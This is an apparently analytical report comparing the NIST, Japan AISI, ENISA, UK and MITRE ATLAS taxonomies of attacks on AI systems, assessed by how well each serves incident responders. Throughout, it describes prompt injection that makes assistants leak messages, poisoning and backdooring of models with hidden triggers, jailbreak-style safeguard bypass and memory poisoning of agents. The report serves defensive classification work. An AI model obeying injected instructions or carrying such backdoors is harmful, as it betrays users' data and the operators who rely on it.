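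Vassilev and colleagues aim to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides. They describe their terminology as a starting point and don't claim to cover the whole field, which produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. They make no recommendations about how much risk to accept, and they deliberately leave aside how organisations should make decisions in light of these attacks, so a responder who finds the right class still has to look elsewhere for instructions.

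### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST's first attempt was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), published as draft NISTIR 8269. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The draft's abstract, which the AI Standards Hub reprints, describes the field as the study of attackers' capabilities, the consequences of attacks, and algorithms that can resist them. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues referred to capabilities and goals instead. The change is small, but it affects investigators, who can observe an attack's consequences but often have to infer its goal.

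In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, Galyardt, VanHoudnos and a colleague objected that the 2019 draft summarised the academic literature in the academics' own terms and concentrated on supervised learning and classification. They urged NIST to take a broader perspective because the taxonomy would help to shape policy and research. Later editions cover many more kinds of learning, as well as generative AI, but academic literature is still their main source, so the objection partly applies to them too.

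In March 2023, NIST replaced the old draft with the first public draft of the present taxonomy, by Oprea and Vassilev. The finished version, by Vassilev and colleagues, is called the 2023 edition although it came out in January 2024. It already divided AI into predictive and generative, and it sorted attacks by the same five criteria as the current edition: system type, stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. It had no index of identifiers. It included a section on "abuse violations" through indirect prompt injection, which the 2025 edition doesn't have. The 2025 edition instead lists misuse enablement as one of the attacker's main goals.

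The 2025 edition also drops a section on deserialisation, the step in which a program loads a saved model from a file. In some common file formats, an attacker can hide code that runs when someone loads the model. The new edition covers only supply-chain attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which hidden code does not. The danger remains, and *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation on the new edition, warns about it at length. A company that has just loaded such a file would find no entry for it in the index, whereas J-AISI classifies it as code injection.

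The index was the main structural addition in 2025. NIST wrote in a bulletin that the index would make the guidelines easier to use and help practitioners communicate consistently. Vassilev also expected it to help companies build products that check compliance and help universities design courses. These are good reasons to have stable identifiers, but the index could serve all of these purposes even if responders couldn't quickly choose the right identifier.

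NIST released the 2025 edition in March 2025 and planned to update the report annually. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026), from ten months later, still listed that edition among the agency's work on AI security. Attack methods may change considerably between editions, so an organisation that uses the report's identifiers needs a way to record attacks that don't have one yet.

### The Japanese criticism

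J-AISI's staff use the NIST taxonomy as a source but think it is too complicated for practitioners. Kiribuchi and colleagues argue, with two examples, that many attack methods fall under several of its headings, which leads to repeated descriptions and makes the taxonomy less useful.

The first is that indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) "describe identical attacks from different objectives". This is only partly right. In Vassilev and colleagues' text, .015 covers the whole section on indirect prompt injection, and .027 covers the part about integrity. The email that makes an assistant forward private messages therefore belongs under .015 but not under .027. But the index lists the two side by side under integrity violations, as though they were alternatives. Any indirect prompt injection that aims at integrity fits both, and the index has no rule for choosing between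 them. The names also describe different kinds of things, since indirect prompt injection is a technique and misaligned outputs are a result.

Model poisoning, the second example, has three identifiers. For predictive AI, it is .011 when the attack targets availability and .026 when it targets integrity. For both predictive and generative AI, it is .051 when the poisoned model comes from a supplier.

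However, the text is less repetitive than the index suggests, because .011 and .026 share a single description, which also explains how the attacks differ. Most of the attacks in that description target federated learning, in which many devices send updates to a shared model. An attacker who wants to make the whole model less accurate usually needs to control a large share of the devices, while one who wants to change only a few predictions can strengthen the malicious update from a compromised device. An investigator would want to know which of these happened.

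The inconsistency between the two cases is a more serious problem. Model poisoning gets a new number for each goal, while direct prompt injection keeps the number .018 under all four goals. To count its cases of model poisoning, a company has to add up the cases recorded under three numbers. It can't use the identifier to find out how many prompt injections were attempts to obtain private data.

### One technique, several goals

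Vassilev and colleagues explain that entries repeat because "the same attack technique can be used to achieve different attacker goals". Kiribuchi and colleagues agree but conclude that a taxonomy should classify attacks by their technical method and list the impacts separately. This shortens the list of attacks, but each attack then needs links to many impacts. Japan AISI links prompt injection to nine impacts in the second edition of the catalogue. Any scheme has to deal with this overlap somewhere, so it is not a strong objection to NIST's scheme on its own.

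The best argument for recording the attacker's goal is that it shows what is at stake. Researchers and criminals, for example, have attacked spam filters for different purposes. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers trained a filter on spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter started to reject legitimate messages. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its filter so that their other malicious mail would get through. Both methods are data poisoning, but customers need to check their junk folders for lost messages after the first kind of attack and need a warning about fraud after the second.

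Classifying by technique still requires thinking about intent. Kiribuchi and colleagues count model extraction as an attack but not distillation by an authorised developer, and they write that the fundamental difference lies in "intent and legitimacy".

These arguments justify recording the attacker's goal somewhere, but they don't show that it should be the main way of dividing attacks. A responder who knows the technique can often choose a defence without knowing the goal. NIST gives one set of defences for indirect prompt injection, whether the attacker is after availability, integrity or privacy, and its two forms of model poisoning share most of their defences. The goal matters more in data poisoning, where accuracy checks can reveal an availability attack but may miss a targeted one.

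### Can a responder know the goal early?

Even recognising that an attack is under way can be difficult. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly. When staff do find something suspicious, it often could match several attacker goals.

| First evidence | Goals it fits | What could narrow them down |
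|---|---|---|
| Many strange queries from one account | All four | The content of the queries and the model's answers |
| False examples in the training data | Availability or integrity; for generative AI, also privacy or misuse | Which outputs have changed |
| Signs that someone has altered the model | All four | Finding the trigger, if there is one |
| Hidden instructions in an email or web page | Availability, integrity or privacy | Reading the instructions |

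Queries are a particularly weak clue to the attacker's goal. An attacker may send them to find an input that evades a filter, copy the model, test whether someone's record was in the training data, or use up computing power. The number of queries isn't enough to identify the goal, since some methods for finding an evasive input need fewer than 1,000. The attacker may also plan to do several of these things in turn.

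An attacker's goal can be even harder to infer from an altered model. A backdoor might make a model misclassify certain inputs, leak data or drop its safety rules, but only when someone uses the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from features that occur naturally in the data. Staff could therefore know that an outsider had tampered with the model without knowing why.

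The attacker's goal is much easier to identify in prompt injection, because the attacker has to tell the model what to do. Staff who find an instruction to forward messages can see at once that the attacker wants private data. Attackers can sometimes hide their goal by encoding their instructions or by using a first message that only directs the model to a second one. Even so, NIST's main criterion probably works best for responders in cases of prompt injection, provided the system keeps a copy of everything the model reads.

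Staff can also infer the attacker's goal from the damage. Since NIST defines a goal as the property that an attacker wants to violate, leaked records are good evidence of a privacy compromise. But the damage doesn't always match the goal. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release on Twitter, and the company took it offline. The public lost access because of Microsoft's response, so the loss is little evidence of whether the users wanted that outcome. Failed attacks are even harder to classify, because there may be no damage to examine.

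Experts can also disagree about the goal even when they know exactly how an attack works. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons the training data of an intrusion detector for industrial plants so that it later misses real attacks. They classify this as an availability attack, perhaps because a detector that misses intrusions is of little use. But the detector's output also serves the attacker, which matches their definition of an integrity violation. If two analysts could reasonably choose different goals here, staff with only a few log entries are unlikely to classify attacks more consistently.

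The two ways of numbering attacks therefore affect how staff record an incident. Staff who find a direct prompt injection can record it as .018 straight away and work out the goal later. But if they find that someone has tampered with a predictive model that didn't come from a supplier, they have to choose between .011 and .026, which means guessing whether the attacker wanted to disable the model or control its outputs. Until they know, they would do better to write "model poisoning, goal unknown" in the incident record, although the record will then lack a standard identifier.

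## Classifying by the part of the system attacked: the Japanese scheme

Staff who find that someone has tampered with a model can classify the attack as "model poisoning" in Japan AISI's catalogue without guessing the attacker's goal, because the catalogue has one class for this attack and lists its possible effects separately. Kiribuchi and colleagues derived the classes by drawing a general diagram of an AI system and working out where each known attack acts on it. Classifying attacks this way often suits an investigation, since staff tend to know which component looks wrong before they know why anyone would interfere with it. It works less well when an attack touches several components or when the system looks nothing like the diagram.

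### A diagram of an AI system

The diagram divides a system into a training environment and an operation environment. In the training environment, developers supply data and design details and train the model. They may then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. In the operation environment, an application feeds inputs from users, sensors or other systems to the finished model. The outputs go back to users or on to equipment that acts on them.

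The application can also look up information in documents that users have stored in the system, which Kiribuchi and colleagues call "internal knowledge", and in outside sources such as websites, which they call "external knowledge". Plugins connect the application to other programs. These parts matter mainly for language models. An assistant that reads customers' mail might use all of them, while a simple spam filter would have none.

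Most data flow from training to operation, but one flow runs the other way when developers retrain a model on inputs it received in use, as the email provider does. Anyone with an account can therefore add to the provider's training data.

### From papers to classes

Kiribuchi and colleagues built their taxonomy in four steps:

1. They extracted attacks and impacts from academic surveys and existing frameworks. These included the NIST taxonomy, MITRE's ATLAS (a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems) and a list of language-model risks from the security organisation OWASP. They added methods from five recent conference papers.
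2. They mapped each attack onto the diagram, considering which component it targets and through which part of the system it acts.
3. They grouped similar attacks into types. They also grouped the impacts, by the component affected and by confidentiality, integrity and availability.
4. They linked each type of attack to the impacts reported in the sources.

The five extra papers had a large effect on the classification because each of their three topics became a separate type of attack. Two of the papers deal with fine-tuning, two with flipped bits in a computer's memory, and one with malicious code in model files.

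The third step leaves the most room for judgement. Kiribuchi and colleagues don't say how similar two attacks must be to count as the same type, so another team could follow the same steps and get eight types or twenty.

### Mechanisms and results

When an attack has several established names, Kiribuchi and colleagues generally choose the one that describes its technical mechanism. For example, people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" for the same attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues call it "prompt injection" because the attacker puts instructions into the model's input. "Jailbreak" describes the result, which is that the model ignores its safeguards, so they list that among the attack's impacts as "safeguard bypass".

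This distinction is useful because an attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to get the same result by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. A report of a "jailbreak" could describe either attack. The operator can try to block malicious text, but needs to replace a model that an attacker has changed.

Stolen models are another example. Model extraction works through queries, but an attacker who shares the computer's physical memory may also be able to recover some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Kiribuchi and colleagues list "model leakage" as the impact of both attacks but put them in different classes. A limit on queries might stop extraction but would not protect the memory.

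The Japanese scheme doesn't apply its naming rule to every class. "Model extraction" refers to what the attacker gets, and "energy-latency" refers to the energy and time the attack wastes. "Training data-related information gathering", a name coined for the scheme, covers several techniques for learning about the training data. The stated reason for keeping some familiar terms is compatibility with the existing literature. This is reasonable, but it means readers can't rely on a class's name to tell them how the attack works.

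### The first edition

In March 2025, Japan AISI listed eleven types of attack, lettered A to K: model extraction, training data-related information gathering, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, energy-latency, prompt stealing, prompt injection, code injection, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer. In prompt stealing, an attacker infers the prompt behind an output, such as an AI-generated image. Good prompts can be valuable because some people sell them.

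Rowhammer is a hardware attack in which an attacker repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row. If those bits hold part of a model, the model may malfunction. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite research in which a single flipped bit seriously degraded a neural network.

The first edition also listed eleven impacts. Five concerned confidentiality: leakage of the model, its training data, information about the application, users' inputs and internal data. Four concerned integrity: model malfunction, interpretability malfunction, safeguard bypass and system compromise. Computational waste concerned availability, and corruption of internal data concerned both integrity and availability. In an interpretability malfunction, the attacker distorts the explanation a system gives for its output. For example, a manipulated heatmap might highlight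 the wrong part of an image and mislead someone checking the model's decision.

The June 2025 paper by Kiribuchi and colleagues kept the eleven types and eleven impacts but added definitions, defences and a table for looking up attacks by impact. It defines model malfunction to include "incorrect, misleading, or degraded outputs", which is broad enough to cover both a filter that lets through one spammer's mail and a filter that random marks have made useless. NIST would treat the first as an integrity violation and the second as an availability breakdown, whereas J-AISI counts both under integrity. Two companies that report "integrity incidents" under different schemes may therefore be counting different things.

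For each attack, the catalogue also lists the capability the attacker needed in published experiments, such as "massive queries to the model" or "access to physical memory". This capability may be more useful to an investigator than the attack's class. For example, if nobody outside the company could have touched the hardware, Rowhammer is an unlikely explanation.

### Twelve attacks and fifteen impacts

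In April 2026, Japan AISI expanded the list to twelve types and arranged them under four attack surfaces:

- **Training** covers the training and fine-tuning data, the programs that train the model, and any inputs that developers reuse for training.
- **Model** covers the inside of a trained model, including its files, its weights, the memory it runs in and the interfaces for updating it.
- **Input** covers what the model receives in use, from prompts and sensor readings to internal and external knowledge.
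- **Output** covers what the model produces, such as labels, scores, text and images.

| Primary surface | Type of attack | Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model poisoning | Training data leakage; model malfunction; interpretability malfunction; computational waste |
| Training | Data poisoning | Training data leakage; model malfunction; failure of unlearning |
| Model | Code injection | System compromise |
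| Model | Post-training model manipulation | Training data leakage; safeguard bypass |
| Model | Side-channel | Leakage of the model, training data, inputs or outputs; model malfunction |
| Input | Evasion | Model malfunction; interpretability malfunction; task abandonment |
| Input | Energy-latency | Computational waste |
| Input | Prompt injection | Leakage of training data, application information, inputs or reference information; model malfunction; safeguard bypass; system compromise; internal data corruption; unintended refusal |
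| Input | Knowledge poisoning | Model malfunction |
| Output | Model extraction | Model leakage |
| Output | Training and reference information gathering | Leakage of training data or reference information |
| Output | Prompt stealing | Leakage of application information or inputs |

When the spammer marks his own advertisements as legitimate, the attack is classified as data poisoning on the training surface, with model malfunction as the impact. The email that tells an assistant to forward a customer's messages is a prompt injection on the input surface. Its impact would be leakage of inputs if the messages were part of the conversation, or leakage of reference information if they came from a store the assistant searched.

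The document contains fifteen different impacts. Six concern confidentiality, four concern integrity, four concern availability, and one, internal data corruption, concerns both integrity and availability. J-AISI added four impacts and renamed "internal data leakage" as "reference information leakage".

| Property | Impacts kept from the first edition | Impacts added in the second |
|---|---|---|
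| Confidentiality | Leakage of the model, training data, application information, inputs and reference information | Output information leakage |
| Integrity | Model malfunction; interpretability malfunction; safeguard bypass; system compromise | None |
| Integrity and availability | Internal data corruption | None |
| Availability | Computational waste | Task abandonment; failure of unlearning; unintended refusal |

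Some of the additions are hard to apply. Task abandonment comes from research on speech translation systems that stop translating, and unintended refusal comes from research on planted documents that stop a retrieval system from answering. In both cases, the user asks for something and doesn't get it. J-AISI links task abandonment only to evasion and unintended refusal only to prompt injection, so staff might need to know how the attack worked before they can name its impact. That partly defeats the purpose of listing impacts separately.

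Failure of unlearning is also an odd fit for availability. The operator cannot delete records, which is in a sense a loss of availability, but a patient who asked a hospital to remove her records would probably see the failure as a breach of confidentiality.

The number of links between attacks and impacts has grown faster than either list. The detailed table in the first edition has 22 pairs of attacks and impacts, and the tables in the second have 34. The first edition lists three types of attack that could cause a model malfunction, and the second lists six. This is a natural result of reading more papers, but it makes it harder to infer the attack from its impact.

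### What changed and why

For the second edition, J-AISI reviewed papers accepted in 2025 at four major security conferences (USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS) and included 64 of them. The papers behind each change show why the old classes had become too narrow.

Japan AISI renamed "Rowhammer" to "side-channel". The old name no longer fitted because several of the new papers describe attackers who learn about a model by observing the hardware it runs on, which doesn't require flipping any bits. For one attack, which steals a model from a graphics processor, Japan AISI lists physical access to a device as the capability needed. In another, attackers use a processor's cache to learn users' prompts to a language model and its answers.

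The new name has the opposite problem, because security specialists usually use "side-channel" for attacks that extract information from a system's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use, whereas Rowhammer changes the contents of memory. J-AISI's description covers "physical surveillance or interference", but the two need different responses. After surveillance, the model still works, and the operator mainly needs to find out what the attacker learned. After interference, the operator also has to reload a clean copy of the model. All the papers that J-AISI cites for model malfunction in this class are about interference with memory, so the impact at least helps to tell the two apart.

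The scheme renamed adversarial fine-tuning "post-training model manipulation" because researchers had found other ways to change a finished model. In one 2025 paper, attackers undo a model's safety training with an unlearning function, which companies may offer so that people can have their data removed. The class now also includes pruning, which removes parts of the model.

The scheme renamed "training data-related information gathering" to "training and reference information gathering". Two new papers showed that attackers can test whether a specific document is in the store that a retrieval-augmented system searches. The technique resembles membership inference, but it leaks information about the document store, even when the training data is safe.

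Knowledge poisoning, which corrupts the document stores a model consults, is the only new main type. Kiribuchi and colleagues had placed it under prompt injection in their comparison with ATLAS. All five papers in the new class date from 2025. The separation makes sense because a planted document, such as a repair manual with wrong advice, can mislead a model without giving it any instructions.

However, the boundary between knowledge poisoning and prompt injection is still unclear. J-AISI classifies a planted document as knowledge poisoning if it makes a system give wrong answers, but as prompt injection if it makes the system refuse to answer. It lists the same capability, "reference data injection", for both. Neither class fits well when an assistant reads a false claim on a live website and repeats it. J-AISI defines knowledge poisoning as adding data to *internal* knowledge, but the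 website is external, and the claim may not contain an instruction that would make it prompt injection.

J-AISI describes its changes as two new attack types, but one of them, data reconstruction, is a subtype of information gathering. Kiribuchi and colleagues had already included it in their June 2025 paper, and all the studies cited for it predate the 2025 conferences. The review of new papers therefore led J-AISI to add one type, broaden three and add four impacts. These changes are modest for a year of research, which suggests that classes based on mechanism can absorb many new attacks without a complete redesign.

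### Attacks on two surfaces

Model poisoning appears twice in the overview diagram, under both training and model. Japan AISI's detailed tables list it under training, its "primary" surface. But only one of the five entries involves tampering with the training program. The other four involve tampering with a model or distributing a malicious model or add-on, and staff would probably look for evidence of these in the model's files.

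The choice affects where an investigation begins. If someone altered the training program, the company has to fix the program before retraining the model, or the new model could have the same fault. If the company downloaded a doctored model, its own training program may be fine, and it needs a clean model from a trustworthy source. In that case, the label "model poisoning, training surface" could lead staff to investigate the wrong part of the system.

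Malicious models are hard to classify elsewhere in the scheme too. J-AISI lists the distribution of a malicious model as a capability for model poisoning, data poisoning, code injection and membership inference, which fall under three different surfaces. A company that discovers it has downloaded a suspicious model therefore can't choose a surface until it knows what the model does.

Model extraction also involves two surfaces, since the attacker sends inputs and studies the outputs. J-AISI classifies it under output. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe defences for both surfaces. An operator can watch for suspicious patterns of queries, or stop revealing how confident the model is in each answer. Someone who relied only on the "output" label might overlook the query logs.

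### Systems that don't fit the diagram

Kiribuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram doesn't suit some designs, such as federated learning, which spreads training across many devices and so has no single training environment to protect.

This makes their comparison with NIST less exact than it looks. They match their model poisoning class to three NIST identifiers, but most of the attacks NIST describes under two of these take place in federated learning. A company that uses federated learning to train a phone keyboard on its customers' devices could follow the match from NIST's scheme to J-AISI's and find a class that wasn't designed for its system.

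AI agents fit the diagram better, because the diagram includes plugins and connections to other systems. But four surfaces give only a rough location for an attack on an agent. Suppose an agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page, saves it in memory and follows it a week later. The surface is "input" throughout, although deleting the page wouldn't remove the instruction from memory.

The second edition includes a paper on self-replicating prompts, which spread from one AI system to another. J-AISI lists them under prompt injection and gives their impact as leakage of reference information. Its list of impacts has no entry for the spread itself, which a responder would urgently want to stop.

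*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, sorts them into eight narrower classes, including attacks on tools, poisoning of memory or document stores, and attacks involving several agents. These classes would help more with the agent that saved the instruction but would be of little use for an ordinary spam filter. J-AISI's broader scheme covers both systems but gives less detail about each.

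### Attacks known from papers

J-AISI's catalogue of "known attacks" mostly shows that researchers have made these attacks work, not that criminals are already using them. Kiribuchi and colleagues explain that the kinds of data and models they list come from published experiments, and that an attack may not be limited to those. For example, an attack that researchers have tried only on images might also work on sound.

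Some of the sources describe attacks outside the laboratory, including an article about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a study of jailbreak prompts found in the wild and a study of malicious code in public collections of models. But the catalogue has no column for how often an attack happens. Prompt injection, which needs only a text box, appears in the same kind of table as attacks that need access to a computer's physical memory.

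Conferences also reward novelty, so a paper on a new way to read a model's weights from a graphics processor is more likely to be accepted than one on an ordinary phishing email. Updating the catalogue from four conferences will therefore tend to add unusual attacks, even if most victims suffer from simple ones. This matters little for red-teaming, since a rare attack may still be worth testing, but a responder who treated all twelve types as equally likely could waste hours on the rare ones.

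Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications took a different approach. According to Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), a ministry committee used the first edition of the catalogue as reference material. The ministry drew on the committee's conclusions for its guideline on technical security measures, *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026). The guideline concentrates on language models and covers just two main threats, prompt injection and denial of service. It covers data poisoning, doctored models and model extraction more briefly as "other threats".

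The ministry chose its main threats because attackers can carry them out by typing prompts, which makes them comparatively likely, whereas data poisoning requires some preparation and model extraction requires persistent access. The ministry bases this on how easy the attacks are, without any count of incidents, so it could be wrong about which ones are most common. Still, its approach gives readers an order for considering the threats, which J-AISI's alphabetical list doesn't.

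The ministry also counts attacks in which someone sends a large number of requests until the application reaches its usage limit with the model's supplier. J-AISI's energy-latency class doesn't clearly cover these, because it is for specially crafted inputs that make a model use an unusual amount of computation. A flood of ordinary requests is a conventional attack, and J-AISI assumes that operators already have defences against those. Staff whose chatbot has stopped responding would want to consider both possibilities.

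The two documents, published a month apart, also use different names for the same event. The ministry describes tampering with the documents in a retrieval system as a possible form of data poisoning. J-AISI's second edition calls it knowledge poisoning and places it under the input surface because the training data haven't changed. J-AISI's classification is more helpful here because staff can tell from it that they should clean the document store and leave the model alone.

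### One criterion or two?

Kiribuchi and colleagues say they classify attacks by technical method. They sorted the attacks by attack surface in the second of their four steps, but left surfaces out of the finished taxonomy. The second edition puts surfaces at the top level and methods below them. This arrangement works neatly only if each method belongs to one surface.

Model poisoning shows that an attack's mechanism doesn't always determine its surface. Knowing the surface doesn't settle the mechanism either, since evasion and prompt injection both act through inputs. Surface (where an attack acts) and mechanism (how it acts) are therefore separate criteria. They often go together, which is why the combined scheme is easy to read, but an incident record should have a field for each.

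Of the four surfaces, the output surface adds the least to what a reader can learn from the impacts. All three attacks under it affect only confidentiality, because the attacker studies the outputs without changing them. The other three surfaces add more. Training attacks, for example, can leak data, change the model's behaviour or prevent unlearning, and in each case the staff know from the surface to examine how the model was made.

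*Agents of Chaos* separates the criteria more strictly. It gives each attack one primary class based on its "decisive causal mechanism", and treats the component attacked, the attacker's objective and the impact as separate dimensions. An attack that crosses several stages of a system's life can still count as a single attack. For example, distributing a poisoned model would need only one class, and the record could list both the training process and the model as affected components.

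Even so, some of the eight classes in *Agents of Chaos* refer to parts of a system, such as memory or tools. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, because mechanisms are hard to describe without mentioning what they act on. The overlap does little harm if staff can fill in the fields independently. When a file's checksum doesn't match, for example, they might record the surface as "model" on the first day and leave the method blank until they know whether the file contains hidden code or altered weights.

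## Choosing between criteria: what each one answers

Official classifications also use criteria other than attacker goals and attack surfaces. ENISA has sorted threats by cause and by the asset affected. The UK government has sorted weaknesses by the development phase in which they arise, and MITRE sorts attacks by the purpose of each step. All of these criteria can describe the same incident correctly, but they suit different readers, and staff can apply some of them much earlier than others.

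### Assets, phases and attack steps

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) lists 74 threats under eight headings, including nefarious activity, physical attacks, unintentional damage, outages and legal problems. For each threat, it identifies the security properties at risk and the assets affected. These assets may be data, models, people, processes, tools or artefacts such as data schemas. It also maps the threats to stages in a system's life.

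ENISA identified threats asset by asset, but its main headings depend largely on cause. It defines nefarious activity as "intended actions", so anyone who files an event there has to know it was deliberate. For this reason, several threats appear under more than one heading. For example, "online system manipulation" covers replacing a model with a backdoored one. ENISA lists it once as malicious and once as a cloud provider's mistake, although the customer ends up with the same bad model in both cases.

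The 2020 list predates the wide use of chatbots and is now mainly of historical interest. ENISA's later framework of good practice for AI keeps the life-cycle approach.

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists vulnerabilities under four phases: design, development, deployment and maintenance. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out the assessment and marked each vulnerability as specific to AI, as an ordinary software problem, or as both.

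Developers can use the phases as a checklist, but a weakness that arises in one phase may be exploited in another. The assessment lists "Inadequate input validation and sanitisation" under design, where it lets attackers manipulate database queries, and again under development, where it lets them inject instructions into a model. Responders would meet both in a running system. The assessment also deliberately avoids ranking the vulnerabilities or relating them to one another. In January 2025, the government followed it with a voluntary code of practice, which sets out what organisations should do in each phase and adds a fifth phase for the end of a system's life.

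MITRE ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one step, such as reconnaissance or gaining initial access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A tactic is therefore a more limited aim than a goal in NIST's hierarchy. For example, an attacker who has got into a company's network has achieved initial access but may not have reached their goal.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) explains that ATLAS draws on both real attacks and demonstrations by red teams and researchers. Mixing the two could mislead responders about which attacks are likely. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that helps by letting users separate emerging techniques from mature ones. It also reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that a project with companies such as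 Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The division between the two is becoming less clear because ATT&CK's October 2026 release added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). NIST's November 2026 draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps the criteria of the 2025 edition. According to NIST, it also has a separate index for attacks on agents.

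### One backdoored model under five schemes

Suppose the email provider replaces its spam filter with a language model from a public repository. Before the download, someone had altered the model to mark any email containing a certain odd phrase as legitimate. The filter works well for two months, and then a wave of scam emails gets through.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes PoisonGPT, a July 2023 demonstration of how an attacker could distribute an altered model. Researchers at Mithril Security changed an open-source language model so that it gave false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models.

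| Scheme | Label for the provider's case | What staff learn from it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Model poisoning, supply chain (.051) | The model was already bad when it arrived | What the attacker wanted |
| J-AISI | Model poisoning, training surface; impact: model malfunction | Someone tampered with the model, and its outputs are wrong | Whether this happened inside the company |
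| ENISA | Model backdoors, model poisoning or online system manipulation | Which security properties are at risk | Which entry to choose |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Insecure AI supply chain, or inadequate security assessment in AI model selection | Which precaution the company missed | What the attacker did |
| MITRE ATLAS | Several techniques in sequence | How the attack unfolded and what has to happen next | What the attacker finally wanted |

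NIST's label works well here because the supply chain is the one main heading that isn't an attacker's goal. Staff can apply .051 as soon as they know the model is bad and where it came from. They also don't have to decide whether a language model used as a spam filter is predictive or generative, because the identifier covers both. If they recorded only an integrity violation, the record wouldn't show that a supplier was involved.

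J-AISI's "model poisoning" is also accurate, although its "training" surface is misleading here because the provider didn't train the model.

Three entries in ENISA's list could apply, and it is hard to choose between them. "Model backdoors" fits best because it concerns models obtained from third parties. "Model poisoning" covers replacing a legitimate model file with a poisoned one, which is very close to "online system manipulation". ENISA lists "processes" as the asset affected by model backdoors but "model" for the other two, so someone who searched the list for threats to models would miss the best match.

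Both British labels are correct, but they belong to different phases. The provider chose a model without assessing its security, which is a design problem, and used an outside component without securing it, which is a development problem. These labels can help prevent a repeat, but they may make the company look more careless than it was. Kressel and colleagues write that most organisations acquire large language models with "little or no method of determining the risks".

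ATLAS needs several labels because it follows the attack from start to finish. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, reproduces the definitions of the relevant techniques:

1. In MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*, the attacker changes the model's weights, either directly or through further training.
2. In MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models*, he uploads the result to a public repository.
3. In MITRE D3FEND's *Model*, the victim downloads it and builds on it.
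4. The attacker then sends an input that contains the trigger. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* mentions this step because a backdoor planted through training data needs it too.

Staff who know this sequence can work out that they should search incoming mail for a trigger, and that other people may have downloaded the same model. The sequence is less helpful for deciding where else to look. MITRE designed D3FEND to connect attack techniques with the files, logs and other digital objects they affect, but it doesn't yet list any such objects for these four techniques.

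A label's level of detail also affects how useful it is to responders. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model*, the broader technique above "Poison AI Model", covers altered weights, an altered architecture and hidden malware. If only the weights are bad, the provider can replace the model. But according to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Artifacts*, malware in a model file can lead to the compromise of the full system, so staff would have to examine every machine that had loaded the file. Responders therefore need to know whether the file contains malware more urgently than they need to know the attacker's goal.

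### Who needs which criterion

In each cell of the next table, the first word shows whether the user normally has the information when it is needed, and the second shows whether the information is likely to change a decision. "Assumed" and "chosen" mean the user is planning for an attack that hasn't happened. The ratings are judgements, and better logs would improve several of them.

| Criterion | Policy analyst | Developer | Red-teamer | Incident responder | Statistician |
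|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom or impact | Yes; yes | Assumed; yes | Chosen; yes | Usually; yes | Usually; yes |
| Component attacked | Usually; rarely | Yes; yes | Yes; yes | Often; yes | Sometimes; sometimes |
| Life-cycle stage | Usually; yes | Yes; yes | Yes; sometimes | Later; yes | Sometimes; sometimes |
| Vulnerability | Later; yes | Partly; yes | Rarely; yes | Later; yes | Rarely; yes |
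| Technique | Usually; sometimes | Assumed; yes | Chosen; yes | Sometimes; yes | Sometimes; yes |
| Attacker's goal | Sometimes; yes | Assumed; sometimes | Chosen; yes | Rarely; sometimes | Rarely; yes |

A policy analyst works mostly with finished cases and has to decide what needs a rule and who should follow it. Classifying threats by life-cycle stage helps because different companies control different stages. If most bad models come from repositories, rules for the companies that run spam filters may achieve little. Classifying by the attacker's goal can show which authority should be interested, since a data protection regulator will care more about privacy attacks than about outages. Analysts rarely need to know which component an attacker touched.

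A system-perspective scheme like J-AISI's suits developers, who know their own system and can go through it part by part. The phases in the British scheme fit their schedule even better. The attacker's goal affects a few of their choices, such as whether to monitor a filter's overall accuracy or test for targeted errors.

Red-teamers get the most from a goal-based scheme because they choose the goal themselves instead of having to guess it, then look for a technique that achieves it. ATLAS helps them more than NIST's taxonomy, since Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and code for imitating real attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. The J-AISI catalogue can still help them check that they haven't ignored a whole part of the system. A scheme organised by vulnerability mainly helps them write up the results, because the vulnerability is what they are trying to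 find.

For responders, the system perspective usually works better. They can disconnect, restore or replace a component, whereas they can't do anything to a goal.

Statisticians need fields that most people fill in and that keep the same meaning for years, but techniques often go unrecorded. Anthropic mapped onto ATT&CK the techniques used by 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected these accounts because it had enough detail to map them, so the results may not apply to attackers who left fewer traces.

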